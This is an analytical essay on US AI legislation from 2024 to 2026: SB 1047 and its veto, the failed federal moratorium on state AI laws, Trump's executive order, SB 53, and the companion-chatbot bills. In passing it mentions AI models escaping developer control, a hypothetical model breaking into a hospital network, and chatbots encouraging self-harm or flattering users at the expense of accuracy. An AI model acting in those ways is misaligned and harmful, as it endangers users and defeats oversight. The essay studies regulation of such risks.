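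Earlier versions of the bill included a provision that addressed a present-day concern. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. The provision therefore required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish their prices, and forbade them to discriminate between customers. The final bill dropped it, and the section numbers jump from 22604 to 22606. The sponsors may have given up this provision to pass those on catastrophic risk, but confirming that would require an explanation from Wiener or the sponsors. The final bill kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which depended on funding in a later budget.

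### Supporters and opponents

In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three such groups. The table sorts them and the other main groups by their usual concerns, based on the committees' lists from April and June 2024 and the June hearing.

| | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (sponsor), Encode Justice (sponsor), Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Redwood Research, FAR AI | None |
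| Labour | Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California, a council of iron workers | None |
| Civil rights and economic justice | Economic Security California Action (sponsor), Latino Community Foundation, Indivisible CA StateStrong; if amended: Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy | None |
| Child safety | None | None |
| Industry | Small companies and investors, including AE Studio, Elicit and Mythos Ventures | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Consumer Technology Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; unless amended: BSA, California Life Sciences |

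Encode Justice could go in more than one row of the table. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, then 19, described it to the committee as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, surprised the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had expected its representative to oppose the bill.

This coalition extended beyond researchers who fear extinction, but it did not yet ally them with the parents of injured children. At the same hearing, the Children's Advocacy Institute testified for a different bill, which would require parents who earn money from filming their children to save part of it for them. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 1047, also spoke "in strong support" of that bill. TechNet had little reason to object, since the bill would cost parents money rather than technology companies.

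No opponent at the June hearing argued that SB 1047 distracted from present-day harms, and neither committee's staff reported such an argument. Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, came closest in the spring, when it said the bill made developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied by citing the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill. Unlike Bender and Hanna, who wanted regulators to turn to existing harms instead, Chamber of Progress wanted developers to have fewer duties.

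The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and it asked the state to wait for federal standards. It did not argue that the bill distracted from present-day harms, though its objection could have supported that argument, since high-risk applications include software that decides who gets a job or a loan. The founder of a weather-forecasting company, who testified alongside the Chamber, said that laws against fraud and impersonation already existed.

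Supporters used present-day harms more than opponents did. When Assembly member Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where he said lawmakers had acted only after the damage. Irwin also remarked that the bill was all members had been hearing about for the past six months, which is perhaps the best evidence in the hearing for the distraction hypothesis. It is less clear whether attention to the bill came at the expense of other AI bills, 38 of which still reached the governor.

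### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. According to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the later votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Opposition in the Senate grew even though the amendments had met some of the industry's objections. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48 Assembly members who voted in favour. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly.

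Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he said he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He warned against curtailing innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

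His point about small models has some merit. The committee had tried to address it by letting a state agency change the threshold for operations, but the agency could not change the $100 million minimum. If a model below that minimum became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover it. But his point supports a broader bill, which would have put duties on more companies. His complaint about high-risk settings is close to the Chamber of Commerce's.

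### Competition or cost?

Pillsbury reported that Newsom had signed eight of the 38 bills while SB 1047 was still on his desk, including ones on deepfake nudes, digital copies of celebrities and election tampering. By the day of the veto, his office counted 17 new laws on generative AI in 30 days. Somewhat fewer than 17 addressed present-day harms, because a few, such as one that wrote a common definition of AI into state law, did little about any particular harm.

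Newsom could have signed both SB 1047 and the bills on present-day harms, so they did not compete directly for his signature. His message praised the legislature for sending him bills on current risks such as misinformation and deepfakes, and having signed so many of them may have made it easier to reject the bill that the industry fought hardest. But nothing he wrote shows that he would otherwise have signed SB 1047.

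On the other reading, Newsom judged each bill by what it would cost the industry. The eight early laws fit this too, since a ban on deepfakes falls mainly on the people who make or spread them. Telling the two readings apart requires a costly bill on present-day harms and a low-cost one on catastrophic risk. That September, Newsom also vetoed AB 2286, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks and had the support of unions worried about jobs. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law on catastrophic risk. Both decisions match what the cost reading predicts, not what the competition reading predicts. But these are only a handful of bills, and he may have had other reasons for each decision.

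The bill's potential costs to developers went beyond safety testing. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that such testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a few per cent of a $100 million training run. Wiener thought the industry's real objection was to liability. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce largely confirmed this, saying that holding developers liable for what others did with their models would by itself make building AI in California much riskier.

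Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination, is a better candidate for competition between the two aims. It passed the Assembly but stalled on the Senate floor at the end of August, the same week both houses passed SB 1047, and never reached Newsom. The timing alone doesn't show that one bill displaced the other. Business groups opposed both, and Bauer-Kahan voted for SB 1047 even though she had the most to lose if it was crowding out her own bill.

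## The attempt to block state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that President Trump named the One Big Beautiful Bill. The National Law Review reported that it would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with limited exceptions. This covered laws on both present-day AI harms and catastrophic risk. A House committee approved the text on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, along party lines.

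The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. By then its drafters had changed the ban to exempt state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia whose no vote would have defeated the bill, later said that she had not known about the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. Its supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down in a race with China. But the House bill put no federal rules in place of the state laws it blocked, and most of those laws concerned present-day harms. The Markup (2025) counted more than 20 California laws, all signed the previous year, that the bill would have stopped the state from enforcing. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so no state yet had a law on catastrophic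 risk from frontier models, and the bill could only have blocked future ones.

### Broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may contain only provisions that affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. The committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* describes his 5 June text, which required states to accept the ban to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme.

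That programme was worth $42 billion. Cruz later narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025), and on 27 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this version could stay in the bill. But tying the ban to broadband backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that a state that regulated AI might still lose its share of the $42 billion, which gave states with little interest in AI policy a reason to object.

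### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most vocal Republican critic. Two of her main issues were children's safety online and the Nashville music industry, according to TIME (2025). The ban threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitations of their voices and likenesses.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists new exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, which let people control the use of their name and image. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that Blackburn hoped the deal would lead Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. So she was willing to let Congress block state laws on catastrophic risk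 in return for protecting the laws she cared about.

But the new text exempted a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law". That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably left the exception with almost no effect. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act applies almost exclusively to AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The same reasoning would apply to a law written specifically to stop chatbots from harming children.

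Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to common law (the law judges make through their decisions), the last item in the list of exempt laws. They pointed out that a comma separated the condition from the list and that common law is too general to single out AI. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. Even if Arnold and Bullock misread the condition, states might have had to spend years in court establishing that their child-safety laws survived.

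The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that the ban already spared generally applicable laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, and that the compromise only named a few more examples. Cruz may have intended this. But Blackburn wanted to protect particular laws, some of them written specifically for AI, and the text left judges to decide whether those laws were exempt.

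Blackburn withdrew on Monday, saying the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Transformer reports that advocacy groups had taken the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders that day, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis were calling her office. TIME gives more weight to criticism from child-safety campaigners. Both accounts could be right, since the analysis gave all these opponents the same argument. According to Sentinel Colorado, Cruz complained that "outside interests" had opposed an agreement that Trump had called terrific.

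Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for the amendment once he saw that he had lost. He said the ban would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to the deal. But all 47 Democrats were in favour of removing it, so only four of the 53 Republicans were needed. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republican rebels, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. The ban might therefore have failed even with Blackburn's support, though party leaders could perhaps have won back one of the four.

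### What the opponents feared losing

Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised the rest of the budget bill and Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", but objected to losing "states' powers to protect our citizens", a phrase that could cover both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. A ban on enforcement would have restricted the attorneys general in their own work. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thanked Blackburn after the vote and said that AI's promise "has to be paired with accountability to the law".

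State legislators feared losing laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had recently acted to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years. She still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that she would also welcome limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce.

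Child-safety groups had similar fears. In Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, the teenage campaigner Samara Gorton described new laws in New York on AI-generated abuse images and dangerous AI companions. She wrote that the dangers of AI were "not some prophecy for tomorrow". Critics had made the same complaint in almost the same words in 2023, but Gorton used it against a ban that also threatened laws on catastrophic risk. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also asked lawmakers to remove the ban.

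Songwriters feared that the moratorium would leave them without an adequate remedy when AI exploited their work or likeness. A union of more than 40,000 dockworkers and other workers, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, wanted states to remain free to protect jobs from automation. The Writers Guild of America East asked its members to call their senators.

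Populist conservatives seem to have worried more about the companies than about any particular law. AP attributed their distrust partly to a belief that social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections. Davis called the ban an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". A researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation objected that Congress would sideline the states just as AI began to upend society (Cochrane, 2025, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*). Greene's objection was closer to an argument about catastrophic risk. She said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so restricting the states was potentially dangerous.

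### Coordination and coincidence

Some of these groups clearly worked together. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that on 21 May it led 77 groups in a letter against the ban, jointly with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Encode had sponsored SB 1047. On 30 June a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders. Its four lead signatories included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards.

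The other signatories, which had very different concerns, included the Future of Life Institute, the civil rights organisation NAACP, the teachers' union AFT, the Music Artists Coalition and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Parents' groups signed too, as did the Children's Advocacy Institute, which had testified for a different bill at the SB 1047 hearing a year earlier. Parents and people worried about catastrophic risk had not been allied at that hearing, but they had now at least signed the same document.

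The timing also suggests coordination. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis just before ten on Sunday evening. By Monday the coalition had a letter that made the same argument about the same clause and also used the ELVIS Act as an example. Transformer counts LawAI among the AI safety groups that deserve credit for the result. If that is fair, people worried about catastrophic risk supplied legal work that helped save laws on present-day harms.

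In the letter, however, the signatories wrote about children, artists, consumers and families and did not mention catastrophic risk. Some may have thought these reasons more likely to persuade senators, and others, including Encode, also worked on present-day harms. Whatever their reasons, the Future of Life Institute was helping to defend the states' power to pass catastrophic-risk laws without having to persuade anyone that such laws were needed.

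Other opponents ran separate campaigns. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes more than 140 civil society groups organised by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that also signed the 30 June letter. The governors wrote as Republicans who supported everything else in the bill. Bannon and Davis contacted Blackburn and Trump privately, and Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Neither man signed a joint letter with the child-safety groups. The opposition seems to have consisted of several organised campaigns, some with members in common, that pressed the same senators in the same few weeks.

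### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again in late 2025, when Republicans sought to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, as Trump wanted. Trump had also drafted an executive order against those laws, but Republicans in Congress persuaded him to wait while they looked for a bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. They then left the ban out of the defence bill, which ARI credited to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

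Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the defeat on the sponsors' tactics. Scalise and Cruz were probably open to negotiation, but they began by proposing to block state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. This gave child-safety groups, Bannon's followers, the left and people worried about catastrophic risk a proposal they could all oppose.

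Trump signed his order on 11 December. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains four main instructions:

- The Attorney General was to create, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in conflict with federal policy.
- The Commerce Secretary was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and, as far as federal law allowed, deny the states that had them BEAD money not needed for building networks.
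- Federal agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such laws or that promised not to enforce them during the grant.
- Two federal commissions were to look for grounds on which existing federal powers might override state laws on disclosure or on what AI models say.

The order's funding conditions resemble Cruz's Senate text, but an executive order has less force than a statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices and routes. Creating a task force does not override any state law, so companies must keep complying unless a court or Congress intervenes.

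Trump also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, and told two advisers to draft a recommendation for legislation. He said the recommendation must not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, although he allowed the advisers to add exemptions. The savings clause Blackburn had wanted was now the president's stated policy, without the condition about burdens.

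But this exemption limited only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. The task force could still challenge a child-safety law, and the Commerce Secretary could still list one as onerous. Trump said elsewhere in the order that a national framework should protect children, which gave officials a political reason to leave such laws alone but did not legally require them to.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that her memo repeated the order's legal grounds, such as the claim that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Democratic Senator Edward Markey had already introduced a bill to bar federal spending on carrying out the order, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) noted.

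The administration's later actions also targeted laws on present-day harms. In July 2026, it issued a proposal that singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado had already repealed that law, so the proposal could change little there, though it could serve as a warning to other states. The White House had also written to oppose a Utah bill that addressed both child safety and catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had signed the coalition's letter in June 2025.

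In August the Justice Department supported Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to produce fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case. The ban protects adults as well as children, so officials could say that it was not a child-safety law and that the order's exemption for such laws did not apply. But Gorton had cited teenage girls whose classmates made nude deepfakes of them as an example of why states needed to act. The filing would have disappointed anyone who took the exemption as a general promise to leave alone state laws that protect children.

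In November the Justice Department created another group, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Within ten months, the department had set up one body to challenge state AI laws and another to pursue misuse of AI under federal law.

### A common threat or shared aims?

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said after the Senate vote that it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". The joint letters support this, since their signatories asked Congress to remove the ban and the June letter did not propose a federal AI law in its place. The ban also covered so many laws that groups with little else in common all had something to lose.

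If a common threat held the alliance together, a narrower ban should have divided it. The Cruz–Blackburn deal came close to testing this, because it offered something to child-safety groups and artists but nothing to people worried about catastrophe. Blackburn accepted the deal and backed out only after critics told her its exception might not work. Transformer therefore argues that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

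That bet is plausible for Blackburn, but less so for the Senate as a whole. The governors and the National Conference of State Legislatures objected to losing power over AI in general, and an exception for child safety would not have restored it. Common Sense Media rejected the deal, but it saw the text as an attempt to roll back child-safety laws, so we can't tell from its refusal whether it would have accepted a sound exception. The preemption clauses that Congress considered in 2026 are a better test.

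There is some evidence of shared aims too. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, which reprints a National Review article from later in 2025, describes Hawley working with Democrats on legislation to allow product-liability suits over AI and create a federal programme for evaluating AI risks. He was also investigating chatbots that sent sensual messages to children. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. People who believe this may want limits on superintelligence for reasons largely unrelated to estimates of extinction risk.

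A common threat therefore explains the size of the June 2025 alliance better than shared aims do, though some members had begun to want the same laws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bannon and Steinhauser were among more than 60 Trump allies who asked Trump to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Their proposal resembles the government licences that some technologists had wanted in SB 1047. It would create a new federal power over AI companies, which goes well beyond defending the states' right to regulate.

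## California in 2025: a catastrophic-risk law and two chatbot bills

While Congress was deciding whether to block state AI laws, California's legislature was writing new ones. In September 2025 it sent Newsom three AI safety bills within days of each other. SB 53 concerned catastrophic risk, while SB 243 and AB 1064 concerned companion chatbots, which talk like humans and can keep up a relationship with a user over time. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. On 13 October he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill.

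### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked for advice from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, whereas SB 53 mainly makes them disclose what they are doing to prevent it.

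In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the threshold of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
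- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Separate suicides linked to a chatbot would almost certainly not count either, however many there were.

The strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about the risks they find, and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries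 of any risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers with less revenue have to publish only basic information about each model, such as its intended uses.

SB 53 comes closest to covering present-day harms in its incident-reporting requirement. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer would have to report this if it injured a single patient, but probably not if the hospital only lost money.

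Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations to the state or federal government, or to certain colleagues, and can sue an employer that punishes them for doing so. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### What it cost to pass

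Lawmakers removed a good deal from the bill between July and September. The table is based on the committee's September analysis and on the earlier analysis of the July text by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | Earlier text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
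| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors included | Contractors excluded |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Only the last change made the bill broader. The committee's staff said Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and called the new penalties "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

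The lack of audits is probably a greater weakness than the size of the fine. SB 53 does not say how safe a model has to be. Each company writes its own framework and can be fined for departing from it, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The state also has to discover for itself when a company has broken its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Excluding contractors makes this worse. The committee's staff noted that the law does not protect outside testers and auditors who report what they find.

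Another amendment barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, accepted this small ban on local rules after spending the spring fighting a federal ban on state AI laws. The amendment did not affect local rules on present-day harms, so Encode's allies in the federal fight lost nothing by it.

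No child-safety group appeared on the committees' lists of supporters for SB 1047, but a year later the list for SB 53 included Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute. It also included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and other groups worried about catastrophic risk, as well as SEIU California and the state's federation of labour unions.

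This support is better evidence of an alliance than the joint letters against the federal ban, because SB 53 did almost nothing for children directly. Encode returned the support by backing AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* quotes Encode's vice president, Adam Billen, among the bill's backers. Still, adding a name to a list takes little effort, and none of these groups had to give up a provision of its own to help another's bill.

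The industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would legally require practices that Anthropic and its main competitors already followed, so that none of these companies could gain an advantage by dropping them. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, whose members include Anthropic, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further.

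In a joint letter, these three associations objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's size, because small companies could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. This complaint was awkward because Wiener had just raised the revenue threshold to meet opponents' concerns, though the working group had made the same point. In the parts of the letter that the committee quoted, the associations accepted that catastrophic risk was real, argued about the law's cost and design, and did not say that the bill distracted from present-day harms.

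### Two bills about the same harm

Democratic state senator Steve Padilla wrote one of the chatbot bills, SB 243, and Bauer-Kahan wrote the other, AB 1064. Supporters of both cited the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian whose parents were suing OpenAI in the Raine case, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. The company may offer the chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot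 from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how often it refers users to crisis services.

The duties to minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, which gives it some reason not to ask. The definition of a companion chatbot is also unclear in some cases. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, for example, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may be unsure whether it covers more general-purpose products. It probably covers ChatGPT, the general-purpose product in the Raine case, because people use it for much more than productivity, but a court may have to decide.

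AB 1064 changed more. The original version would have required AI companies to have their products audited for safety. By September, the bill instead prohibited offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or taking part in sexual exchanges. It also restricted chatbots that prioritized agreeing with a user over accuracy. Critics objected that this would leave companies and regulators to decide what was true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

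*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how the two bills became rivals. Industry groups at first opposed both. After Padilla agreed to drop independent audits and exempt some video games and smart speakers, CCIA and Chamber of Progress began supporting SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's paediatricians then withdrew their support for SB 243. The paediatricians feared the weakened bill could "mislead parents" into believing their children were protected.

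Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. But two people who spoke anonymously to Lima-Strong said his office had helped with the last amendments to SB 243, so he may have settled on that weaker bill before either reached his desk.

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lima-Strong found smaller sums. In the first half of 2025, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, CCIA and a start-up coalition called the American Innovators Network together spent about $500,000 on lobbying in California, on these and many other bills. Common Sense Media itself spent over $94,000. These figures don't disprove the claim of a multimillion-dollar campaign, because they leave out individual companies and the third quarter, when lobbying on the two bills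 probably peaked. The American Innovators Network also spent over $50,000 on digital ads, including some warning that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms".

Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. In his message, reproduced in California's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he called the conduct that AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent" but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, including how to check its output for bias and misinformation. He cited SB 243 as a step he had already taken on the problem and promised to develop another bill in 2026.

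His worry about a ban was plausible. Language models give varied answers and users find ways around their safeguards, so a cautious company might have decided that no general chatbot could meet the standard. But companies could have built more limited chatbots for children, which is what Bauer-Kahan meant by "safe by design". A narrower standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care to prevent the same conduct, might have met his objection, although he did not suggest one in the message.

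The table compares the three bills in the form in which they reached Newsom.

| | SB 53 (signed) | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The public, from catastrophes; safety staff, from retaliation | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties to known minors | Users under 18 |
| What companies must do | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Disclose that the chatbot is not human; keep a suicide-prevention protocol | Offer minors only chatbots that cannot foreseeably do specified harm |
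| Who may sue | Attorney General; employees punished for reporting | Anyone injured by a violation | State officials; injured users |
| Main supporters | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic, unions, child-safety groups | CCIA and Chamber of Progress, by the end | Common Sense Media, Encode, paediatricians, Attorney General Rob Bonta |
| Main opponents | Chamber of Progress; unless amended, California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet | TechNet, American Innovators Network; several child-safety groups withdrew support | TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network |

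If these bills competed for Newsom's approval, the competition was between the two chatbot bills. He signed SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064. His veto message mentioned SB 243, the other chatbot bill, but not SB 53. Having a weak law on a present-day harm made it easier for him to reject a stronger one on the same harm, so there is little need to cite catastrophic risk to explain the veto.

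### Why injured users can sue under only one of the laws

A user injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order making the company comply, the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, and legal costs. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missing framework or an unreported incident.

Part of the explanation is that the two laws create different kinds of duty. A user who harms himself after talking to a chatbot with no suicide-prevention protocol can argue that the missing protocol contributed to his injury, whereas a developer that fails to publish its safety framework breaks the law without injuring anyone in particular. After a catastrophe, the victims' claims might also exceed what the company could pay. It makes sense for the state to enforce rules meant to work before anyone is hurt. But this is an argument for strong public enforcement,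 and it doesn't explain why the legislature cut the maximum fine or removed the audits.

The other part of the explanation is political. Wiener had already refused to put a private right of action in SB 1047, and even without one the industry fought that bill mainly over liability. Adding one to SB 53 would probably have lost him Anthropic's support and made a second veto likelier. SB 243, by contrast, included a right to sue from early on. It appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July description of the bill, which still required audits at that point. Later amendments removed the audit requirement but kept the right to sue.

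Companies usually resist private lawsuits, and the American Innovators Network complained that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits". But CCIA and Chamber of Progress could accept the bill's right to sue because Padilla's amendments had left companies with fairly simple duties. A company that gives the required notices and follows a sound protocol may have complied with the law even if its chatbot goes on to hurt someone, and the victim would then have to rely on other law, such as negligence. Both groups opposed AB 1064, which also let victims sue, but over what a chatbot was capable of doing.

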